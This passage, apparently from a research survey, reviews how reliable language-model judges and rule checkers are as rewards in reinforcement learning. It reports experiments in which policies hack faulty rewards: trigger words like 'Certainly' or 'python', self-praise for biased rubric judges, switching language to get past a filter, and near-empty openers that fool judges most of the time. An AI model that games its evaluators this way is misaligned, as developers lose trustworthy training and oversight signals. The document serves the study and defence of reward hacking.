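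A policy gets stronger as it trains, so a fixed judge may gradually lose its ability to reject the policy's mistakes. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it compares different models rather than one model at different stages of training. The gap between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B is also much larger than the improvement a policy usually makes in one run. Gupta and Joshi treat the decline as a hypothesis, since nobody has measured it directly in reinforcement learning.

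### When the labels are uncertain too

Without an answer key, an audit has to get its labels from people or from other judges. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how well judges mark single rubric criteria in *RubricEval*, such as whether a list runs from the oldest item to the newest. They started with 20,685 criteria that people had written or checked, and had four judges mark responses against them. They dropped the items on which all four agreed and had the same judges mark the rest again, one criterion at a time. The items on which the judges now agreed became the easy set. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, then read the four judges' explanations for each item still in dispute and gave their own verdicts. The 1,452 items on which these two models agreed became the hard set.

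On the hard set, the balanced accuracy of twelve judges ranged from 55.65% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84.81% for o3, or a J between 0.11 and 0.70. The way Pan and colleagues built the set probably widened this range, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the four judges whose disagreements defined the hard items, and o3 helped decide the labels. But Gemini 3 Pro had neither role and still reached 83.04%, while GPT-5.1 reached 72.28%, so the judges do seem to differ in accuracy.

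Two people labelled a sample of 160 items from both sets, and their labels matched the benchmark's only 85% of the time. Scores in the mid-80s may therefore be about as high as the labels can reliably measure. The hard set contains about 7% of the original criteria, so its error rates don't apply to ordinary rubric marking. Small judges scored poorly even on the easy set, where Llama-3.1-8B got 63.79% and Qwen2.5-7B 65.18%, compared with about 90% for the best judges.

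Marking one criterion at a time was more accurate than marking the whole list at once. On a mixture of both sets, GPT-4.1 scored 82.17% with separate calls and 70.44% with a single call, writing out its reasoning in both cases. On the hard items alone, the scores were closer, at 63.23% and 59.03%. Separate calls with reasoning also made judges more consistent with each other. Three judges marking the same responses passed between 55% and 80% of the criteria in a single call without reasoning, and between 62% and 74% with separate calls and reasoning. In training, eight outputs and ten criteria require 80 separate calls for each prompt instead of eight.

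An agent, which is a model that carries out tasks by using tools, may tell a customer that a booking is confirmed when it in fact failed. A judge that reads only the transcript can mistake the confirmation for success. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, measured this error on simulated customer-service tasks, where a program can check the final state of the database. The judge's false-pass rate was 17.3% with a generic prompt and 11.5% with a rubric that the researchers had refined on labelled transcripts.

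These rates correspond to 9 and 6 transcripts out of 52. Chance could easily produce a difference of three, so the evidence for the refined rubric is weak. The same 7-billion-parameter model served as both agent and judge, so self-preference may have contributed to the errors. The experiment shows that judges can credit failed tasks, but it gives little idea of how often stronger judges do so.

Research proposals are harder still to judge, because no database records which one was better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between two proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on scores, and the benchmark keeps only labels in which they reported strong confidence. On the remaining 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers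 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher.

With so few pairs, 60% is about 55 matches, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 25. This is weak evidence that even the best model could supply a useful reward for research proposals. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the model had a fair chance, estimating that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and that the model generated very little reasoning text. More effort might raise both figures. The human figure may be lower on ordinary proposals, where researchers often have no strong opinion.

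### Panels of judges

A common remedy for unreliable judges is to take a vote among several. Adding judges makes the vote steadily more accurate if each judge is right more often than not and their errors are independent. Kohli tested how independent real judges' errors are.

The main test used natural language inference, in which a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. For every pair of judges, Kohli then calculated how strongly their errors were correlated. With *k* judges and an average correlation φ, the number of effective votes is

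$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

On MNLI, one of the inference datasets, φ was 0.391, so nine judges gave 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 effective votes. An unlimited number of similar judges would give only 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6. When scores are averaged, nine such judges would reduce the typical error to about 68% of one judge's, and an unlimited number would reduce it to about 63%. Nine independent judges would reduce it to 33%.

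Kohli repeated the test on two other inference datasets, SNLI and AlphaNLI, and on RewardBench, and simulated how accurate the vote would have been with independent errors:

| Dataset | Vote of nine judges | Best single judge | Predicted vote with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

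The best single judge matched or beat the panel on every dataset, although a developer would need labels to identify that judge. On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were still wrong on 9.1% of them. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced the panel's effective votes from 2.18 to 1.94. Using only the best judge from each of the seven families didn't help either, as that panel had 1.93 effective votes.

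Ambiguity can't be the main explanation for the shared errors, though some of them may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. The panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, where the labels don't come from a vote.

CARE, a method from Zhao and colleagues, tries to remove the errors that judges share instead of outvoting them. It treats each judge's score as a mixture of the answer's quality and hidden influences, such as length, that affect several judges at once. It estimates these components from the correlations between judges' scores, without any labels. It then has to decide which component is quality, and one version picks the one that accounts for the most shared variation. If length affected all the judges' scores more than quality did, this rule would pick length. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking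 for such cases with a small set of human ratings.

CARE had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores. Its largest improvement, 26.8%, was over a majority vote, which is a crude way to combine numbers. Over a plain average on the same dataset, the improvement was about 9%. One version of CARE beat the majority vote on all six datasets with two-way choices, but the other fell below it on three. On one of those three, it was right 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for the majority vote.

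Kohli found smaller gains from other ways of combining votes. Two standard methods, one of which used the correct labels to weight the judges, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and the performance predicted for independent judges. Kohli argues that CARE faces the same limit but didn't test it. The two sets of results may also differ because Zhao and colleagues used small judges, whose individual biases may be larger and easier to separate. Gupta and Joshi note that neither approach has been tested in reinforcement learning. During training, the policy's outputs change constantly, so the correlations that CARE estimates at the start might not hold later.

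### Do judge benchmarks predict training results?

RewardBench 2 and similar benchmarks rank judges by their accuracy on fixed answers, but the benchmarks' labels can favour some judges over others. Language models, including GPT-4o and Claude, helped set the labels for parts of RewardBench 2, so a judge that shares their mistakes would get credit for them. Kohli used the original RewardBench for this reason.

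A judge's accuracy does predict training results when the differences between judges are large. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Yan and colleagues in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse, while judges with 92% or more improved it. Smaller or more specific differences are less informative. xVerify, a language-model checker, was far more accurate on fixed answers than a popular rule-based checker, but using it as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points more. A judge that marked checklists was less accurate on RewardBench than specialised reward models but trained better policies. A benchmark can therefore help a developer rule out poor judges, but it isn't a reliable way to choose among good ones.

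One reason is that most test sets don't resemble the groups of outputs that GRPO compares. RubricEval, for example, has only one response per instruction, so it can't show whether a judge's mistakes cluster within groups, where they would partly cancel out. Rule checkers' mistakes do cluster this way. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight outputs for the same prompt, although the prompt's difficulty may explain part of it.

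Test sets are also small compared with the number of outputs in a training run. Suppose a phrase that fools the judge appears in one output in 5,000. A set of 1,452 answers would have about a 25% chance of containing it. A short run of 100 steps with 256 outputs each would produce it about five times, and each time the policy could receive a reward for it, which would make the phrase more common in later outputs.

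Measuring the judge on the policy's own outputs during training avoids some of these problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor did this with a judge that gives the probability that an answer is correct. They had adjusted these probabilities using 1,024 labelled responses from other models. During a run on ordinary mathematics problems, the probabilities differed from the actual accuracy by an average of 7 percentage points, and they found no sign of reward hacking. The adjustment failed when they trained only on problems that the policy mostly got wrong at the start. The judge's average probability was then 28%, but only 17% of the answers were right.

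Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the judge, and their main run lasted only 100 steps. Reward hacking began after more than 100 steps in some of the planted-bias experiments by Wang and colleagues.

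## Training experiments with errors planted in the reward

An audit on fixed answers can count a critic's errors but can't measure their effect on a policy. To measure that effect, researchers start from a reward they trust, such as an answer key or a set of unit tests, and plant a known error in it. They train one policy on the clean reward and another on the faulty one, then score both with the clean reward. The two runs differ only in the planted error, so a gap that recurs across repeated runs must come from it.

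### Random flips

The simplest way to plant errors is to reverse some rewards at random. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, did this while training Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems. For a random share of the questions, every right output earned 0 and every wrong output earned 1. With 40% of questions flipped, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards. Training failed when 50% were flipped.

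J is 0.2 with 40% flips and zero with 50%, so both results fit the prediction by Rad and colleagues that noise slows learning but doesn't stop it as long as J is positive. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B's training collapsed with 30% flips, which doesn't fit the prediction because J is still 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning. Llama also did worse than Qwen with clean rewards.

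Another of their experiments makes the Qwen result less impressive. They stopped checking answers and gave the policy a reward of 0.025 for each stock phrase it used, such as "First I need to", up to a total of 1. Accuracy still peaked at 70.21%, then fell as the policy wrote so much that it ran out of space before answering. Most of the rise from 5% therefore required no information about which answers were right. Accuracy peaked 5.6 points higher with clean rewards and 1.8 points higher with 40% flips. By this rough comparison, the flips removed about two-thirds of the gain from checking answers.

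It also matters which rewards flip together. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained policies on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed. They flipped 10% of the test results in four different patterns and recorded the best reward on 90 other problems, using correct test results:

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
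|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean reward) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for all outputs in a group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's result for all outputs in a group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for one output | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test's result for one output | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Flipping the rewards of a whole group lowered scores by about a point or less, while flipping those of single outputs lowered them by 3.0 to 4.6 points. Most of these figures come from only one or two runs, but both policies show the same pattern, and GRPO's arithmetic gives a reason to expect it. Flipping a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it, so when 10% of groups are flipped, the average signal keeps its direction and 80% of its strength. If all the outputs in a group are equally good, their rewards stay equal after the flip, and the policy learns nothing false from them.

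Flips on single outputs do disturb such groups. Among eight correct programs, there is a 57% chance that at least one loses its reward. If exactly one loses it, that program gets an advantage of −2.65, although it is as good as the others. On a question that the policy gets right 90% of the time, 62% of the signal remains under flips on single outputs, according to the formula from El Mansouri and colleagues.

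Lv and colleagues had argued the reverse, that flips on single outputs have little effect because they only make correct rewards rarer. The disagreement may arise because they used PPO, an older method that compares each output with a predicted reward instead of with its group, as GRPO does. Flipping the rewards for a question on which every output is wrong reinforces them all under PPO but changes nothing under GRPO.

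Plesner and colleagues also varied the rate of whole-group flips for Qwen3 8B. Late in training, the average reward was within 1 point of the clean run at rates up to 20%, 2 points lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%. These estimates are imprecise. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The experiment also drew new flips each time the policy returned to a problem, so the errors could average out, whereas a judge that consistently misgrades certain answers would repeat the same errors.

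### Labels taken from the policy's own mistakes

A wrong answer key produces the same error each time its problem is used in training. Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that, on MATH-500, a policy trained entirely on wrong labels scored within 5 points of one trained on correct labels. These labels were Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own answers that had been marked wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of them and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang then removed the correct labels, 16.4% of the set, using GPT-5 Pro, a rule checker, a GPT-5 judge and manual checks.

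When trained with the remaining 12,769 wrong labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained with clean labels, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. It still beat the untrained model when each had one attempt at a question, but scored up to 6.1 points lower when each had several.

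During training, the average reward was 149% higher with the wrong labels than with correct ones. The wrong labels were mistakes the policy already tended to make, so matching them was easier than finding the right answers. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop.

Random labels, such as whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, did even more damage and left the policy 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. Such labels are harmless only while the policy never matches them, but it will sometimes match a whole number by chance, and a single match in a group of 16 outputs gets an advantage of +3.87. On such a question, right answers never earn a reward and a wrong one occasionally does, so J is slightly negative, which may explain the drop in accuracy.

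The results of these papers are more consistent than their titles suggest. With 10% of the labels wrong, the average score over five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points. With half of them wrong, five variants of GRPO, including the forward correction from Cai and colleagues, finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with clean labels. Lv and colleagues found a drop of 3.8 points when they flipped 40% of the rewards. Zhu and Kang's evidence is strongest against the claim that labels hardly matter.

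### The dispute over random rewards

Shao and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B rewards unrelated to its answers. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. The Qwen gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition whose problems appeared after the model's last update.

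The effects of random rewards should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues proposed that the cap on each update prevents this by cutting off some changes more often than others. The resulting bias would favour habits the model already has, in this case reasoning in the style of computer code. Another group calculated that this bias is too small to provide a signal. They also found gains in models outside the Qwen family, and attributed the gains to the strength of the model instead.

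*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a different explanation, that the model had already seen the test problems. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct 54.60% of them, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark that the model couldn't have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. But memory may not fully explain the results. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both improved with random rewards on two kinds of reasoning task that suited them, but not on harder logic problems. This suggests that the gains also depend on how well the task suits the model.

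The dispute is still open, and it weakens many claims about noisy critics. If random rewards can raise a model's score by 21 points, a noisy critic that raises it by 25 may have taught the model very little. The problem is widespread, since Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that train a policy, and 44 of them use a Qwen model. A training run with random or format-only rewards is a more useful baseline than the untrained model.

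### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, avoided memorised test problems by generating new sums, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with four outputs for each of 64 questions per step. They chose a difficulty at which both policies started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a correct rule checker. Then they gave the rule checker one fault at a time and tested the trained policies on 500 new sums:

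| Fault in the rule checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
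| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

According to Egashira and colleagues, random errors and systematic false negatives delay learning, but the policy eventually reaches similar accuracy. Most of the results fit this description, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps when the checker rejected half of its correct answers.

When a checker wrongly rejects right answers, a policy can often still learn by finding a form of answer that the checker accepts. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both then learned to do the sums. Some right answers must still earn a reward, so the policy has nothing to learn from on a subject where the checker rejects every answer.

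Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers within 10% of the correct value, nearly every output earned a reward after about 50 steps, and accuracy then plateaued.

The two trigger words had very different effects, although the checker treated them identically. The policy trained with "Certainly" opened its answers with the word and then mostly worked through the sums correctly. The policy trained with "python" wrote something that looked like a Python program, followed it with a made-up output and gave that output as its answer. Training reinforced the whole way of answering that came with each word.

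The broad pattern held across three repeated runs, with two other training algorithms and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### Which triggers cause a collapse

To measure whether a trigger goes along with good or bad answers, Egashira and colleagues define its conditional advantage:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^*$$

Here *S<sub>t</sub>* is the set of outputs that contain trigger *t*, and *A\** is the advantage each output would get from a correct checker. *C* is positive if outputs with the trigger are better than average and negative if they are worse.

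They trained OLMo3-7B 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Before training, every phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the policy's outputs. Four of the runs show how frequency and conditional advantage combine:

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
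| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

The phrase "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was just as strongly linked to wrong answers but less than half as common, and the policy learned to do the sums without it. The outcome may depend on whether the policy learns to use the trigger phrase or to answer correctly first. If it learns to answer correctly first, most of its outputs already earn a reward, so the trigger adds little. Phrases linked to right answers spread even when they were rare, because they became more common as the policy improved, and they then caused a plateau.

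Gupta and Joshi say the damage follows conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. This product is a useful shorthand, but it doesn't rank these four runs correctly. "Let me verify" has a slightly negative product and gave the best result, ahead of two phrases with positive products.

The effect of a checker's fault depends as much on what the policy tends to write as on the fault itself. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the fault that ruined the other two policies had no effect on it. A rule that accepted wrong answers of a certain length was also hard to exploit, unless the policy's answers tended towards that length anyway.

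The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. The researchers halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, so that it passed only those that were too high or only those that were too low. This reduced the initial errors but produced worse policies, probably because the reward now pushed every estimate in one direction.

An unreliable trigger did less damage, which matters because natural judges are seldom fooled every time. When "python" earned a false reward 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the word at all, and its progress was close to that of the clean run.

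The researchers also tested replacing the faulty checker with a correct one on some training steps as a remedy. Doing this on one step in ten was mostly enough to turn a plateau in learning into a delay. With "python", one in ten only slowed the collapse, while one in two prevented it. In most cases, the policy kept the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted everything, so the policy learned only from the steps with the correct checker. The remedy therefore requires a trusted checker for up to half of the training, which removes much of the reason for using a cheaper one.

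### Biases planted in a rubric judge

In the arithmetic experiments, a trigger earned full reward regardless of the answer. Wang and colleagues planted a milder error, a bias that only adds to a judge's score, in a training environment called CHERRL. One judge scores each output against a rubric, and another checks only for a planted feature and adds a bonus of 0.5 if it finds it. The environment records the two scores separately, so researchers can see which one the policy is raising. Both judges use Qwen3.5-27B, and the policy is Qwen3-4B.

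The experiments tested four planted biases, one at a time, toward particular words, warm closing phrases, a rigid three-part format and self-praise. Each bias was tested on two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medical questions. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. It did not learn to use the closing phrases on VerInstruct or the format on HealthBench, possibly because these features are rare in answers on those datasets.

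Wang and colleagues date the start of hacking to the step where the total reward has diverged from the rubric score and the planted feature has become common among top-scoring outputs. To look for early signs that would predict this step, they calculated an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, before any hacking. This is the odds that a good output contains the feature divided by the odds that a poor output does, so a ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good outputs. If 10% of good outputs and 17% of poor ones contained self-praise, for example, the ratio would be about 0.54.

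| Dataset and bias | Odds ratio | Hacking begins at step |
|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench, closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 1.09 | 116 |

Within each dataset, hacking started earlier for biases with higher odds ratios, probably because a feature common in good outputs spreads as the policy improves, even before the bonus has much effect. With three biases per dataset, the order would match this well by chance one time in 36. The comparison also covers only the settings where hacking occurred.

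The odds ratio doesn't predict how quickly a bias spreads once the policy has found it. To predict the speed, Wang and colleagues looked at how easily Qwen3-4B could produce each feature on request. It succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials for words, closing phrases and self-praise, but in only 66% for the format. The format was also the only feature that spread slowly. It took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring outputs, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. Since only one feature was hard to produce, this is weak evidence that harder features generally spread more slowly.

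The biases that the policy took longest to find did the most damage. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. It scored 44.4 after training with a bonus for particular words, 43.2 with one for closing phrases, and 36.1 with one for self-praise. Self-praise also caused the largest drop on a test of instruction following, from 31.7 to 23.7. It had the lowest odds ratio on both datasets, which agrees with Egashira and colleagues' finding that triggers linked to poor answers do the most harm. Rare triggers of this kind tended to disappear in their shorter runs, but in CHERRL the policy eventually found them.

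A general benchmark could fail to detect the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the policy that had learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, while the one trained without the bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge may also favor self-praise.

### Finding the start of hacking in training logs

In ordinary training, nobody has the two scores separately. Wang and colleagues therefore built an agent that searches the training logs for signs of hacking. It can read the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores, but not the planted bonus. The agent compares early and late outputs and forms a hypothesis about what has changed. It then measures how common the suspected feature is at different steps and narrows down when the feature began to spread.

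Their definition gives a range of plausible starting steps for each run. The agent found hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting step fell outside these ranges by a total of 11 steps. General coding agents with the same logs were off by 80 to 329 steps in total. Simpler monitors, which examined a few outputs at a time without comparing steps, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. The agent cost about five cents per run.

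Its explanations of the hacking were less reliable than its estimates of when the hacking began. In the run with closing phrases, its estimate was within seven steps of the actual start, but it described the problem as padding. A developer who acted on that diagnosis might penalise length and leave the actual bias in place. All six runs in the test contained hacking, so the test could not measure a false-alarm rate.

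### From planted errors to natural ones

Planted errors may be easier for a policy to find than some natural ones. Egashira and colleagues chose phrases that already appeared in at least one in 20 outputs, and Qwen3-4B could produce most of the features in CHERRL when asked. These experiments therefore show what happens when a policy can already produce the output that a flaw rewards, but not how many such flaws a real judge has.

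A real judge may also have several flaws at once, and even two known errors can interact in unexpected ways. Egashira and colleagues combined the checker that rejects English with the one that rewards "Certainly". Qwen switched to Chinese, which kept it from writing the English trigger word, and its training was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed completely.

Plesner and colleagues tested natural errors on their programming problems by replacing the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's true reward peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 for real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge from the same family, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct results, but the small judge's acceptances were wrong more often. The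 drop looks like reward hacking, but the experiment doesn't show what the policy exploited, and each judge was used in only one training run.

Another way to study natural errors is to remove them. Zhu and Kang did this with BIRD, a dataset for turning ordinary questions into database queries. They checked 600 training examples by hand and corrected the 372 that contained mistakes. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected examples than after training on the originals. The errors were in the answer keys, so people had to correct each one only once. With a judge, they would have to correct its verdicts on new outputs throughout training.

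## Training with critics on questions that have a right answer

When a real judge supplies the reward, nobody knows all of its errors in advance, and the policy may learn to exploit one before researchers discover it. These errors are easier to study on questions with a known answer, because the answer key provides a true reward whether or not the judge is given the key.

### A judge that accepted empty answers

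*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was the larger Qwen2.5-72B. The judge received the question, the policy's output and the answer key, and only had to decide whether the output's final answer matched the key. During training, the policy's outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94.26% of the trained policy's outputs were the same short phrase, which introduced a line of reasoning with nothing after it. Nearly all the rest were similar openers. The judge marked about 90% of these outputs as correct.

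An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. Qwen2.5-72B was right 94.3% of the time on VerifyBench, a set of human-labelled answers that Yan and colleagues built to test judges that have an answer key. That is above the 92% that was enough to improve a policy in the group's training experiments. But VerifyBench consists of genuine attempts at questions, so it can't show how a judge handles a response that makes no attempt.

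Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on ten responses with no content, including single punctuation marks and openers in several languages. They used five sets of questions and always supplied the answer key:

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
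| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier, fine-tuned to check answers | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist the same responses. The highest rates matter more for training than the averages, because a policy can exploit a judge with a single response that works.

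In the Qwen2.5 family, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models had good accuracy and fairly low false-positive rates, while the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models accepted empty responses more often. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large model tends to solve the question itself and then compare the key with its own solution instead of the policy's. To test this, they gave the models only the response and the key, without the question. Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder mathematics problems. On a set of general reasoning questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation is at best incomplete. Many general questions also can't be graded from the key without seeing the question.

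Asking the judge to reason before each verdict and taking the majority of five verdicts had mixed effects. For Qwen2.5-72B, this lowered the rate from 51.4% to 5.3% on questions from many subjects but raised it from 87.6% to 95.5% on GSM8K.

A more targeted remedy is to train the judge on empty answers. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini solve 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it as incorrect. They added these examples to 160,000 ordinary labelled answers and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the mixture. The judge's average false-positive rate fell to 0.1%, and it still agreed closely with human graders on real answers. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples, since a judge trained on those alone already had an average rate of 1.1%. Adding the truncated solutions mainly lowered the worst-case rate, from 11.5% to 2.9%.

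Zhao and colleagues tested this judge only on fixed responses, not as a reward in training, where a policy can keep searching for new phrases. Gupta and Joshi describe another group's experiment that did include training, with a judge fine-tuned to reject strings that had fooled it. Over ten runs, average false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the fine-tuning prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets. A new search still found strings that the fine-tuned judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

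### Why more accurate checkers add only a few points

Rule checkers rarely accept an empty answer, but they reject many correct ones. Huang and colleagues found that rule checkers missed more correct answers when stronger models wrote them, so the problem gets worse as policies improve. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that found 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct.

Huang and colleagues combined the two kinds of checker by having a judge with 1.5 billion parameters recheck only the answers that a rule checker had rejected. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with the rule checker alone. The rechecking lengthened training by about a quarter.

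Gupta and Joshi then fine-tuned a judge of the same size to make it more accurate. Among answers that the rule checker had rejected, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and more of the answers it accepted were correct, as a share of the total it accepted. But the policy trained with it scored only 55.6% at its best checkpoint. They report that the judge's rewards diverged from GPT-4o's near step 450, as the policy learned to exploit the judge. The 55.6% score doesn't reflect any damage after the best checkpoint.

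Judges that write text before their verdict may be easier to exploit. In tests, simple patterns such as empty symbols and garbled text fooled these judges up to 77.9% of the time, whether or not they had been fine-tuned for checking. Judges that return a verdict directly were much more robust, and Huang and colleagues saw no sign of reward hacking when they used one of them in training.

Even without hacking, better checking has produced modest gains, such as the 0.8 points from xVerify. Gupta and Joshi report that TinyV, a small model that reconsiders a rule checker's rejections, added 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%. TinyV's false-positive rate is unknown.

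The theory of random errors gives one reason. A rule checker that rejects 14% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones has a J of 0.86. A perfect checker would raise J to 1 and widen the average reward gap by only about a sixth. The possible gain is much larger when the rule checker performs badly. On a set of general science questions, it recognised only 47% of correct answers, so perfect checking would more than double the gap. The combined checker from Huang and colleagues added 3.6 points on those questions and 2.3 in mathematics.

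*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) supports this explanation. It compares policies trained with rule checkers to policies trained with language-model judges, and finds that a strong judge matters much more when answers are hard to check. It also recommends using a general-purpose model as the judge over one fine-tuned for checking, because GPT-OSS-120B, a general-purpose model, agreed with the paper's reference labels 95.24% of the time.

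### Teaching a policy when to say "I don't know"

Without an answer key, the judge must rely on its own knowledge, and developers may hope the policy will acquire some of it. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested whether this happens, using 814 training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". Each run used 750 questions for training, with 120 steps of GRPO, and about 750 others for testing.

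A policy earned 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for a rejected answer and 0.5 for "I don't know". With a perfect grader, answering earns more on average than "I don't know" whenever the policy has more than a 50% chance of being right. The graders included the answer key, judges of about the policies' size that did not see the key, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge that did not see it either.

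With a faulty judge, the point at which answering becomes worthwhile shifts. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right. If the judge's errors are random, the expected reward for answering is FP + J*p*, so answering beats abstaining when

$$p > \frac{0.5 - \mathrm{FP}}{J}$$

Unlike in ordinary GRPO, the false-positive rate doesn't cancel out here, because the reward for abstaining doesn't depend on the judge.

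The judges return a probability that the answer is correct, and the researchers choose how high it must be for the judge to accept. The table applies the formula to the error rates of one judge, Qwen3.5-9B, at four such thresholds. The last two columns give the behaviour of the Llama policies trained with it, first on ordinary test questions and then on former capitals that Llama could name before training:

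| Share of answers the judge accepts | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Answering pays when *p* exceeds | Test questions refused | Known capitals of former states refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (default) | 13% | 49% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| 64% (same as the answer key) | 26% | 18% | 57% | 26% | 42% |
| 49% | 42% | 6% | 85% | 48% | 88% |
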